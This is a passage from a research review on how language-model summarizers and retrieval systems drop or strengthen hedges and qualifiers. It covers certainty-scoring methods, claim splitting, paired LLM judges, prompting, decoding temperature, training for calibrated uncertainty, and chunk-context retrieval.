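The simplest measure counts words from a list of hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", in the source and the summary. It detects a deleted "may" but not one that has moved to another claim. If the source says "Inhaler X may reduce attacks" and the summary says "Inhaler X reduces attacks and may help children", the count is the same, although the main claim has lost its hedge. Word lists also miss unusual hedges. In clinical notes a question mark can be the only sign of doubt, so Du and colleagues included it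 in their list.

A trained certainty scorer is a small language model that has learned from sentences rated by people and scores each text separately. Belem and colleagues tested two of them on scientific findings that other models had edited to sound more or less certain. One scorer barely detected increases in certainty, the error that matters most here. On a scale from −1 to 1, its median change was −1.03 when an edit lowered certainty but only +0.04 when an edit raised it.

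The other scorer's results suggest why. It rated a sentence beginning "These findings suggested" at 0.997 out of 1 for certainty, so changing "suggested" to "strongly support" could raise the score only to 0.999. Asking a language model to score each text separately didn't solve the problem, as the median change was about zero.

The choice of scorer can reverse a result. According to an LLM judge, LLaMA 3.3 lowered certainty more often than it raised it when rewriting X-ray sentences. According to a trained scorer, about 8% of the rewrites were more certain than the originals and 1% were less certain. Neither result alone is a sound basis for concluding whether the model tends to raise or lower certainty.

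### Text overlap

Older overlap scores count shared words, so they hardly change when "may reduce" becomes "reduces". BERTScore gives credit for paraphrases by matching each token in one text to the token with the most similar embedding in the other, then averaging the similarities. A lost hedge affects very few tokens, so it hardly changes this average either.

Du and colleagues found that clinical outputs from plain prompts had BERTScores of 82 to 85%, although fewer than half of the retained findings kept their original level of certainty. A stricter prompt raised that share from 43% to 63% in Claude Haiku 4.5's handoff summaries, while BERTScore rose only from 83.5% to 85.9%.

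BERTScore uses little of its scale, so a score of 82% means very little without scores for deliberately bad summaries of the same documents. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026), which describes a system for splitting sentences into claims, compared BERTScores across 16 combinations of model, settings and dataset and found that they differed by less than 0.05.

Tran and colleagues preferred a score based on embeddings of whole claims. It spreads results out more, but it relies on cosine similarity, which is often high between a claim and its denial. Their system also deletes one of any two claims whose similarity is at least 0.92, treating it as a duplicate. They found that the similarity between "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution" can reach about 0.94. A claim and its negation could easily score as high, and the system would then delete one of them.

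### Automatic entailment

An entailment model classifies whether a source supports a claim, so it should reject "reduces" when the source has "may reduce". Some tools do this more reliably than others. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, labelled 80 claims by hand and compared their labels with those from two automatic methods. An off-the-shelf entailment model differed from the hand labels on 32 claims in one configuration and 12 in another, while a prompted language model, GPT-4o, differed on five.

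Even a perfect entailment check would miss omissions. Metropolitansky and Larson used four methods, including their own, Claimify, to extract claims from 396 long answers by Microsoft Copilot. They measured how many of the claims followed from the source and how much of the source the claims covered. For coverage, a language model split each sentence into details, identified those a fact-checker could verify, and checked whether the extracted claims included them.

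| Method | Claims that follow from the source | Verifiable details covered |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore has the best entailment figure but lost 44% of the details. A claim can follow from its source and still leave details out. For example, "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" follows from a sentence that gives 50 stars and 13 stripes, but it omits both numbers. The coverage measure would be a good basis for finding lost qualifiers because it starts from the source. Its designers agreed with 97% of its coverage labels in a sample of 80 sentences. To find lost qualifiers, it would need to count phrases such as "may" and "in adults with mild asthma" as details.

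### How splitting into claims deletes qualifiers

Many evaluation tools split a text into small claims and check each one, which helps locate errors in a long answer. But the split can remove a qualifier before the check. The tool may then report an error that the text did not contain, or mark a claim as correct when it was never in the text.

Early tools aimed for "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) argued that these can be too small. A claim about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, can look true because a document about another Ann Jansson seems to support it. They proposed adding only as much detail as a claim needs to keep its original meaning when read alone.

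If a claim includes Jansson's date of birth and the document doesn't mention it, the whole claim fails, even if the document supports the main point. In a test on 812 claims, human review suggests that restoring context caused this kind of problem for about 2% of claims with one prompt and 10% with another. Gunjal and Durrett's own method adds details that identify an ambiguous name, but it was not designed to restore a hedge or a patient group.

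Claimify's designers asked whether missing context would change a fact-checker's verdict. In their example, John Smith's support for government regulations comes up in a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker might find that he opposes regulation of AI, which would make the claim look false even though the original sentence was accurate.

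To measure the effect of missing context, Metropolitansky and Larson wrote the fullest version of each extracted claim, searched the web separately for the extracted claim and the fullest version, and compared the verdicts. The verdict changed for 11.5 to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extraction method and search engine. Some of those changes may come from the separate searches, which can return different pages for reasons unrelated to the missing context.

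The test also checks claims against the web rather than against their source. If other trials show that Inhaler X works, dropping the "may" would not count as harmful. A summary of one trial report should be checked against that report.

CREDENCE shows how a scoring rule can reward a harmful split. One of its inputs describes a vaccine "that was tested on 3,200 volunteers" and reduced symptoms by 35%. The system puts the number of volunteers and the result in separate claims. When a language model later rejoined them, the atomicity score counted the longer sentence as a violation. The full set of claims still includes the size of the trial, but a tool that checks only the claim about the result doesn't receive it.

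Other splits lose part of the meaning. Tran and colleagues split "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" into one claim about the crash and one about the website. The result gets perfect scores for atomicity and for preserving names, dates and numbers, although neither claim contains the causal link. Conditions can be lost in the same way, because the system splits sentences at adverbial clauses. "Inhaler X may reduce attacks if patients use it daily" could become "Inhaler X may reduce attacks" and "Patients use it daily", the second of which presents the condition as a fact.

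Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, keep the qualifiers attached but score them separately. Their example gives France a population of 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. TriQua stores this as a core claim (France; has population of; 64.5 million) with two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. The score is

score = supported parts / all parts

If only the year is wrong, the claim scores 2/3, and the evaluator can see which part failed. A tool that scores the sentence as a whole would give it 0.

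On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores differed from human ones by 0.079 to 0.085 on average, compared with 0.087 to 0.090 for VeriScore. This is a small gain, and the human scores also counted small facts separately, which favours partial credit. Partial credit works poorly for some qualifiers. A summary that gets three parts right and reverses a fourth, "not for people with liver disease", would score 75%, but a doctor could not safely use it.

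TriQua also scores only what the generated text contains. "Inhaler X reduces attacks" has a core claim and no qualifiers, so TriQua would miss that the summary left out the patient group. Splitting the source the same way and searching the summary for each part would fix this. Certainty would need its own label, because Liu and colleagues list qualifier types such as time, place, cause and provenance, but not certainty.

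Short claims, such as one-line summaries, may be better checked whole than split into parts. On a collection of fact-checking tests, direct checking had an F1 score of 86.2 with one model and 87.6 with another, compared with 85.9 and 83.5 for TriQua.

### Citation support

Citation checks test whether the cited passage supports a sentence. They can detect a finding attached to the wrong study, but the result depends on how much of the claim the checker reads. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a text that describes Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. An extraction tool could shorten this to "Miller has been described as an architect". A page about a building architect named John Miller would then support the shortened claim, though it is not evidence for the original.

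In one experiment, web evidence supported both the short and the full version of many claims. But for 7 to 10% of all claims, the evidence found for the short version did not support the full one. A citation score based on the short claims would count that 7 to 10% as successes. Checking the full sentence against its citation avoids this error, but it still can't reveal a caveat the sentence leaves out.

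### A paired LLM judge

Belem and colleagues use GPT-5.4 mini to compare the source and rewrite directly, which avoids the main weakness of scoring them separately. The model compares the two unlabelled texts once in each order, and each time it explains what makes each text sound certain before giving a rating on the five-point scale.

The researchers convert the answers to numbers from −2 to 2, where a positive number means the rewrite is more certain. If both answers favour the same text but differ in strength, the weaker one counts. Contradictory answers count as a tie.

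Judging each pair in both orders matters because the judge's two verdicts conflicted on 7 to 18% of pairs in the scientific tasks, depending on the task and the model that wrote the text. Its explanations tended to cover the second text more thoroughly. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, reviewed the conflicting cases and rated half of them as ties, but could not resolve another third.

An early version of the judge, which offered only "Text A", "Text B" and "Tie", did well on findings edited to be more or less certain but worse on pairs that were supposed to be equal. Each row covers 100 pairs.

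| Intended change | Judged more certain | Judged less certain | Tie | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More certain | 91 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Less certain | 0 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| None | 9 | 4 | 62 | 25 |

The judge found a shift in 13 of the 100 unchanged pairs. Some of those shifts may be real, since language models wrote the paraphrases and may have raised certainty by accident. But 13% is close to the lowest distortion rate the researchers reported for their five original models, which was 12.5% for GPT-5.4 nano's plain-language X-ray sentences. Judging error could account for most of a rate that low, but not for most of the much higher rates in news rewriting.

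To validate the final version, the researchers recruited 138 people, excluded nine after quality checks and had the other 129 compare texts on the same five-point scale. Each person rated 20 of 240 pairs. Agreement between raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The researchers then measured how well each rater's ordering of the pairs matched the average opinion of the other raters. The correlation was 0.34 for the average person and 0.47 for the judge. On this evidence, the judge predicts the consensus at least as well as one person. That is a modest standard, because a panel would also do better than one person.

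The validation pairs were all scientific findings, so they don't show how accurate the judge is on X-ray sentences. The raters were US adults with university degrees, not radiologists, and a doctor who uses a phrase such as "cannot be excluded" every day may interpret it differently.

### What a score means when people disagree

People can recognize a clear change in certainty, but they disagree about whether a slight difference in wording is a change at all. Three of the researchers also rated 150 of the edited pairs. Their agreement was about 0.74 when an edit had deliberately raised or lowered certainty and 0.22 when it was supposed to leave certainty alone. Many ordinary paraphrases differ only slightly, which probably explains much of the low alpha.

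Averages are also more reliable than individual ratings. If one rater has reliability r, and raters make independent errors, the average of k raters has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Each pair in the validation study received nearly 11 ratings. If we treat the alpha of 0.25 as r, the formula gives 2.75/3.5, or about 0.79. The consensus is therefore a reasonable target, even though one person's rating is a poor guide to it.

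For the same reason, a rate over hundreds of summaries deserves more trust than a verdict on one of them. It still needs correcting for the judge's errors. Suppose a judge detects 91% of real increases and wrongly reports an increase in 9% of unchanged claims, as in the test above, and that no claims became less certain. If the judge reports increases in a share p of claims, the true share is about

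(p − 0.09) / (0.91 − 0.09)

A reported rate of 40% corresponds to a true rate of 38%, but a reported 10% corresponds to only about 1%. Real shifts are often subtler than the deliberate edits, so the judge probably misses more of them than this calculation assumes.

Judging errors also affect some statistics more than others. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of claims as more certain and another 5% as less certain, the measured share of shifted claims rises by 10 percentage points, but the gap between upward and downward shifts stays the same. The finding that a model leans toward certainty can therefore be more reliable than the total number of shifts.

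Evaluators can probably judge whether a qualifier is present more easily than how strong it is. They can tell fairly clearly, for example, whether a summary includes "in adults with mild asthma". It makes sense to record presence and strength separately, and to use the paired comparison only for hedges that appear in some form.

### An audit by stage

None of these measures shows where a RAG system lost a qualifier. An audit can, if the system saves the prompt as well as the answer. The evaluator picks 100 qualified claims from the documents and, for each one, writes a question that cannot be answered well without the qualifier. The evaluator then checks whether the qualifier reached the prompt, still linked to its claim, and whether it appears in the answer at its original strength.

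Suppose the results are as follows:

| Point in the system | Qualifiers remaining | Lost since the previous point |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | 100 | |
| Prompt | 70 | 30 |
| Answer, at original strength | 35 | 35 |

Of the 65 losses, 30 came before generation and 35 during it. Splitting and search lost 30% of the qualifiers they handled, while the model lost 50% of those it received. Fixing generation would help more in this system. If the model kept every qualifier it received but search did not improve, 70 would survive, compared with 50 if every qualifier reached the prompt and the model still lost half.

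The evaluator can divide the 30 early losses by checking whether a chunk contained both the claim and its qualifier, whether the search returned that chunk and whether the reranker kept it. The 35 later losses include qualifiers missing from the answer and hedges replaced with more confident wording. If the answer says "may" but the source's "may" never reached the prompt, the hedge should not count as preserved.

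Claims that disappear entirely also need their own count. In Du and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5's handoff summaries retained 55% of the marked findings and kept the level of certainty for 43% of those, so about 24% of all marked findings survived at their original level of certainty. Reporting only the 55% or only the 43% would overstate how much survived.

An audit of 100 claims is large enough to find a large problem but too small to compare two similar systems. If 70 qualifiers reach the prompt and the model loses half of them during generation, that 50% loss rate has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

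The audit also needs a control run in which the model answers the same questions with the full source in its prompt. If the model still loses half of the qualifiers, its answers should preserve about 50 of the 100. A much lower number would suggest that the model overlooks qualifiers in long documents. A much higher number could mean that fragments are harder to interpret than the full source, or that the search tends to miss the qualifiers the model is most likely to preserve. Giving the model only the claim and its qualifier would help separate these explanations.

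Belem and colleagues and Du and colleagues always gave the model the full text to rewrite, so their rates measure only losses during generation. Hiray and colleagues' study of credit card agreements tested models both with retrieved chunks and with the whole agreement. When answers within 5% of the correct amount counted as right, the error rate with the whole agreement was still nearly three-quarters of the rate with retrieved chunks. The study scored only the final amounts, so a model could ignore an exception and still get full marks if the exception didn't affect that customer's bill.

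## Why models strengthen claims, and what prompts and training change

Models drop hedges even when the whole source is in the prompt, so better search can't prevent all the losses. Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model would turn "may reduce" into "reduces". Nobody seems to have isolated any of them in an experiment, but some fit the existing results better than others.

### Habits from published writing

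Many scientific findings are already overstated in the text that models learn from. Belem and colleagues cite studies of human writing, including a study of press releases and health news by Sumner and colleagues (2016), as evidence that science journalism tends to remove hedges from findings. A model trained on a lot of science news could reproduce that pattern.

Differences between tasks fit this explanation. When the prompt asked for a *New York Times* sentence instead of a paraphrase, Claude Haiku 4.5's distortion rate rose by 27 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's by 15. Both adopted openings typical of science news, such as "Researchers have". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original "We find", and its rate rose by only 7 points. Radiologists have established conventions for expressing degrees of doubt, and the models changed X-ray sentences less often.

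Imitating the news can't be the whole cause, though. The same models also strengthened claims in plain paraphrases, and the news sentences they wrote shifted certainty more often than real ones did. Peters and colleagues suggest that developers may also contribute by training models to trust scientific sources in order to limit misinformation, which could lead a model to overrate scientific claims in general. They did not test the idea.

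Models may also be learning from text that other models have edited. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared abstracts from 16,754 machine-learning papers written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with 28,192 from after it. Hedges such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed (9.29 and 9.25). Since an average abstract has 177 words, hedges went from about one in every three abstracts to one in every four. Two of the four conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, have papers from both periods, and hedges fell by 31% and 21% respectively.

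Jang and colleagues think this fits with language models removing cautious wording, because a change in research norms should have increased assertive words too. That argument is weak, since authors could have started hedging less without using more assertive words. The decline is also too large to attribute easily to models alone. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate by Liang and colleagues that language models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If those abstracts had started with an average number of hedges and lost every one, the overall rate would have fallen by 22.5%, slightly less than it did. Models could account for most of the decline only if machine-learning authors used them far more than the estimate suggests, or if lighter edits removed hedges too.

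### Training summaries that have already lost their hedges

Du and colleagues suggest that models inherit a bias from training data in which writers have often removed hedges for simplicity. Increasingly, those writers are other models. *RASPER* (2026) describes a summarizer for hospital discharge notes. Its designers had no suitable annotated summaries to train it on, so they had GPT-5.4 mini write a target summary of each note and trained their own model to reproduce it. The training reduces

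loss = −log p(target summary | note)

If a note says "possible pneumonia" and the target summary says only "pneumonia", training makes the model more likely to drop the hedge. Some targets probably contain such errors, because in Belem and colleagues' paraphrasing test GPT-5.4 mini made 9.8% of X-ray sentences more certain and only 1.3% less certain. A later training stage rewards summaries that help predict patients' outcomes, which would favor keeping a hedge only if the hedge improved the prediction. Losses could plausibly spread from one model to another through such targets, but this has not yet been measured.

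### Rewards for confident answers

A model trained on human ratings will learn to give confident answers if the raters prefer them. Belem and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues (2024), who compared how models from different stages of training answered questions. The models began to favor confident wording after they were trained on human preferences. Human raters also penalized expressions of uncertainty, as did the reward models that developers train to predict human ratings.

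Peters and Chin-Yee offer a similar explanation for the broad claims in newer models' summaries. They reasoned that a model still in development should overgeneralize less, and ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, did produce fewer broad summaries than ChatGPT-4o. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one model and a preview may already have been through the same training. Anthropic also trains its Claude models on preferences, yet they had the lowest rates of overgeneralization in the study.

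More recent work shows that preference training can also increase hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, before and after training on an LLM judge's preferences. Across three tests, its answers contained 2.3 times as many hedges after training. "Seems to be" and its variants appeared four times as often, while "possibly" rose by only a fifth. These are raw counts, so longer answers could explain part of the increase. Still, preference training seems to pass on whatever wording the judge favours, confident or not.

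Neither experiment involved summarizing a source. In question answering, a hedge expresses the model's own uncertainty, and a model that has learned to leave out such hedges may or may not also remove a source's hedges when summarizing it.

### Brevity, belief and priority

Leaving out hedges saves words, but brevity explains only part of the effect. News rewriting still raised certainty more than paraphrasing did after Belem and colleagues controlled for length and similarity in meaning. Du and colleagues' clinical results are also evidence against brevity as the main cause. All three of their models preserved certainty better in handoff summaries, which have to condense a note, than in patient versions, which mainly put it into plain language. Du and colleagues think this is because clinicians expect hedged language.

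Models don't seem to strengthen claims because they already treat them as true. Belem and colleagues asked each model for its view of every scientific finding and combined its stance and certainty into one score. The correlation between this score and the change in the finding's certainty was about −0.1, which is close to zero and, if anything, the opposite of what prior belief would predict.

Failure to recognize hedges does not fully explain why models drop them. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 78.4% of clinical findings correctly but often failed to keep their certainty in its summaries. It was no less accurate when Du and colleagues gave it two to five findings at once, classifying 80 to 82% correctly. The share of groups it ranked in exactly the right order fell from 86% for two findings to 48% for five. Errors on individual findings could explain most of that fall, because a model that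 is right about each finding 82% of the time is right about all five only 37% of the time.

These results support Du and colleagues' view that the problem is more that models give hedges low priority than that they fail to recognize them. Prompts are a better test, because an instruction to keep hedges doesn't teach a model what a hedge is. If the instruction works, the model could already recognize them.

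### What to ask for in a prompt

Peters and Chin-Yee compared a plain request for a summary with two longer prompts. One included the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had improved accuracy in an earlier study. The other told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad claim. Twenty of the abstracts themselves contained one.

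| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Asking models for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), enough to raise a rate of 50% to about 66%. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that this is a version of "ironic rebound", in which trying not to think of something makes people think of it, but they stress that this explanation is untested.

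The paper's counts suggest that the accuracy prompt may do less harm than it appears to, at least in the two older models whose shifts are broken down by kind. In GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of all 200 abstracts, the prompt raised shifts to the present tense from 41 to 47 and shifts to recommendations from 5 to 10, but shifts from a specific group to a generic fell from 51 to 47. In GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries, shifts to the present tense rose from 23 to 33, while shifts to generics stayed at 31. The prompt therefore changed the tense more than it removed patient groups or numbers. DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4o had larger increases, but no such breakdown is available for them.

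Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts, one at a time: "Preserve semantics of the original text", "Do not hallucinate" and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewrites. The third instruction reduced exaggeration the most. The share of paraphrases that became more certain fell from 26.7% to 24.6% with the first two instructions, and to 19.4% with all three.

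Rewrites then raised and lowered certainty about equally often, but around 40% still changed it. Some of those changes are probably judging errors, and the paraphrasing prompt still included its conflicting instruction not to copy phrases from the source.

In their guarded prompt, Du and colleagues told models to use only information in the source, add no diagnoses or interpretations, and keep hedged statements hedged. The share of retained findings that kept their level of certainty rose by 7 to 19 points, to 62.5% at best. The prompt also led models to retain more findings. The last two columns show the share of all marked findings that survived at their original level of certainty, calculated by multiplying the two rates.

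| Task and model | Retained findings at same level, plain | Guarded | All findings at same level, plain | Guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 63% | 24% | 42% |
| Handoff, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 63% | 23% | 39% |
| Handoff, gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 56% | 24% | 33% |
| Patient, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34% | 43% | 11% | 16% |
| Patient, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 46% | 18% | 22% |
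| Patient, gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 48% | 18% | 24% |

The labels have the problems described earlier, but those problems affect both prompts, so the gains are more trustworthy than the rates. The gains support the idea that priority matters, since one paragraph of instructions nearly doubled what survived in Claude Haiku 4.5's handoffs. Patient versions improved less, perhaps because using plain language competes with keeping hedges.

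The three sets of results are compatible. "Accuracy" is a vague target, and a model can change "was effective" to "is effective" without adding anything obviously inaccurate. The prompts that helped specified what the model had to preserve. If ironic rebound were a general effect, "Do not hallucinate" should also have made summaries more certain, but increases in certainty fell slightly when Belem and colleagues added it. The studies also measured different things, so if a prompt made a summary preserve hedges better but turn more past-tense findings into broad present-tense claims, each study would detect only one of those changes.

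None of these prompts mentioned patient groups, time limits or contraindications. Naming such qualifiers would also make sense, but these studies don't show how well that works.

### Why lower temperature helped in one study and hurt in another

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At temperature T, a token with probability pᵢ gets the new probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

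At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, so they recommend low temperatures for summarizing science. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased distortion of certainty by 9 to 20% across their models, compared with sampling at temperature 1 from the most probable words. Most of the additional shifts made claims more certain.

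The studies used different models, and Peters and Chin-Yee's low-temperature results cover only 400 summaries. But the two results could also come from the same mechanism. Suppose a model gives "reduces" a probability of 0.4, "may" 0.3 and "could" 0.3. Sampling produces a hedge 60% of the time, but greedy decoding always picks "reduces" because it is more likely than either hedge alone. English has many ways to hedge a claim, so this could happen often.

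Randomness can also raise the rate of generalization that Peters and Chin-Yee measure, because they count a whole summary as generalized if it contains a single broad claim. Suppose a summary reports ten results and the model has a 10% chance of putting each one in the present tense. Sampling would produce at least one present-tense claim in 65% of summaries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Temperature 0 would produce none, because the past tense is more probable every time. This explanation is untested, but on either explanation, temperature 0 only makes the model use its most probable wording more consistently, which helps if that wording keeps the qualifier and hurts otherwise.

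Other experiments also suggest that no single setting is best. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, had nine models choose phrases such as "very likely" to describe predicted probabilities. Higher temperatures made the phrases match the probabilities slightly better but made the choices much less consistent. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries changed the sentiment of their sources in about 22% of cases. Mirostat, an alternative sampling method, showed promise, mainly in small and medium-sized models, but the best remedy depended on the model and the bias.

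### Teaching a model to express its own doubt

Most recent training methods for hedging address a different problem, which is that models sound sure of answers they are unsure of. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, developed a method called faithful uncertainty tuning:

1. The model answers the same question ten times.
2. For each answer, software estimates the model's confidence as the share of the other answers that don't contradict it.
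3. A table converts that number into a hedge. For example, 0.4 to 0.55 becomes "possible", 0.55 to 0.7 becomes "likely", and anything above 0.9 becomes "certain".
4. A second model works the hedge into the answer, or software adds it at the end.
5. The original model trains on the hedged answers.

The researchers scored how well the certainty of the wording matched the model's confidence, where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training. Prompting them to express uncertainty raised this to between 0.55 and 0.59, and training with hedges worked into the sentence raised it to between 0.71 and 0.79. In the largest model, the share of correct answers fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Generating the data took 15 hours, and training one model then took about two and a half hours on a single chip.

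This would not stop a summarizer from strengthening its source. Suppose a model summarizes the inhaler trial ten times and writes "Inhaler X reduces attacks" every time. Because the answers agree, the method would estimate high confidence and produce "It is certain that Inhaler X reduces attacks", which is worse than the original error. If all ten summaries kept "may reduce", it would produce "It is certain that Inhaler X may reduce attacks". Here "certain" refers to the model's answers and "may" to the evidence, but a reader could easily confuse the two.

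Methods from 2026 also aim to match a model's stated confidence to its accuracy. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. Its reward follows the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). This encourages a model to state 70% confidence when it is right 70% of the time, but the reward doesn't depend on how much certainty a source expressed.

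*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes a step in which a model rewrites each sentence to convey a chosen level of confidence without changing its content. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) does something similar and gives the rewriting model a list of hedges with estimates of how confident each sounds. Developers could probably adapt both to summarization by taking the target confidence level from the source text instead of from the model.

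Models also use hedges inconsistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, calculated how confident 13 models were, on average, when they used each hedge in each of 11 sets of questions. The confidence behind a given hedge was fairly stable within one set but changed between sets. Much of the apparent consistency in how most models ranked their hedges came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A "may" that a model adds itself is therefore a poor substitute for one it failed to copy from the source.

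Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave models a probability and a measure of its reliability, so the models had nothing to estimate. They still chose poorly matched phrases, especially for reliability. It is safer for a summarizer to copy the source's hedge than to judge its strength and choose a new word.

### Training a model to keep the source's certainty

Belem and colleagues propose training on rewrites that preserve certainty, or penalizing a model whenever its output is more or less certain than the source. Du and colleagues propose fine-tuning on their benchmark or rewarding models for preserving uncertainty. No one seems to have trained a summarizer in any of these ways yet and measured how many more qualifiers it keeps.

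Training on pairs looks more promising than training on good examples alone. For the inhaler trial, the preferred summary could be "Inhaler X may reduce night-time attacks in adults with mild asthma" and the rejected one "Inhaler X reduces attacks". Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the first but does nothing to lower that of the second. If the probabilities rise from 0.01 to 0.02 and from 0.02 to 0.04, the good summary has become more likely, but the bad one is still twice as likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead increases the margin between them:

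margin = log p(preferred summary | source) − log p(rejected summary | source)

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with DPO on the same data and training budget. The model had to give a higher probability to the better of two legal responses, where the worse one might, for example, be ungrounded. On one test, its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 60.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 72.7% with DPO. On another, it rose from 56.4% to 58.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 91.7% with DPO. The comparison favours DPO because the test scores the same margin that DPO trains, and ranking two finished texts is easier than writing a good one. The gap is still large enough to make DPO worth trying on pairs of hedged and unhedged summaries.

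Such pairs would have to cover more than hedges. If the rejected summaries always omit "may" but include the liver warning, the pairs don't teach the model to keep the warning.

### Too many hedges

A model can also add doubt that the source didn't express. If a summary of a systematic review changes "reduces" to "may reduce", a doctor could wrongly pass over an effective treatment. If a summarizer hedges everything, readers can't use its hedges to tell weak findings from strong ones.

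Du and colleagues found little sign that asking models to preserve hedges makes them weaken claims. With these prompts, the share of retained findings that became less certain stayed at 1 to 2%. But their benchmark contains no findings that the source states are definitely present, so it could not detect a model that turned "pneumonia" into "possible pneumonia". Belem and colleagues' sources did include confident claims, and about 21% of the paraphrases were less certain than the original, even with all three added instructions.

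The choice of reward matters more than the choice of prompt, because training affects every later summary. A reward that counts hedges would teach a model to add them everywhere, and the image model's 2.3-fold increase shows how easily a judge's preferences can spread. Penalizing the absolute size of δ, the change in certainty, would discourage both strengthening and weakening claims. The reward would also need a penalty for leaving claims out, since a model could otherwise avoid every error in certainty by omitting whatever the source hedged.

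## Designing retrieval systems that keep qualifiers

Prompts and training can protect only the qualifiers that reach the model. Designers can also change what a system indexes, what it retrieves and which answers it allows. Most of these designs have been tested on whether they find relevant text or answer correctly, not on whether they keep qualifiers, so the case for using them for that purpose rests largely on how they work.

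### Adding context to chunks

A chunk that begins "It should not be given to people with liver disease" is hard to find with a query about Inhaler X and hard to interpret once found. In September 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* proposed having a language model read the whole document and write, for each chunk, a note of 50 to 100 tokens on where it fits in the document. The software puts the note in front of the chunk before computing its embedding and adding it to a keyword index. For the liver warning, the note might be "From the safety section of a 12-week trial of Inhaler X in adults with mild asthma".

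Anthropic measured how often relevant documents were missing from the top 20 chunks, averaged over collections that included code, fiction and scientific papers.

| Search method | Relevant documents missed |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of plain chunks | 5.7% |
| Embeddings of chunks with notes | 3.7% |
| The same, plus a keyword index with notes | 2.9% |
| The same, plus a reranker | 1.9% |

Only the drop to 3.7% is due to the notes alone, since keyword search and reranking often help without them. Anthropic put the one-time cost at $1.02 per million tokens of documents.

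The prompt for the notes specifies context that improves search and does not mention qualifiers, so a note that names only the drug and the section would satisfy it. Anthropic recommends adapting the prompt to the subject, and a hospital could ask for the patient group, the duration and any exceptions. The hospital would also have to pass the notes to the model that writes the answer, because that model can't use notes that are only used for search. A language model writes the notes, so they can lose hedges too.

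Late chunking is a cheaper method that embeds the document before splitting it. As Günther, Mohr and colleagues (2024) explain in *Late Chunking*, the embedding model processes the whole text and produces an embedding for every token, which reflects the text around it. The software then averages the embeddings t₁ to tₘ of the m tokens in each chunk:

chunk embedding = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₘ) / m

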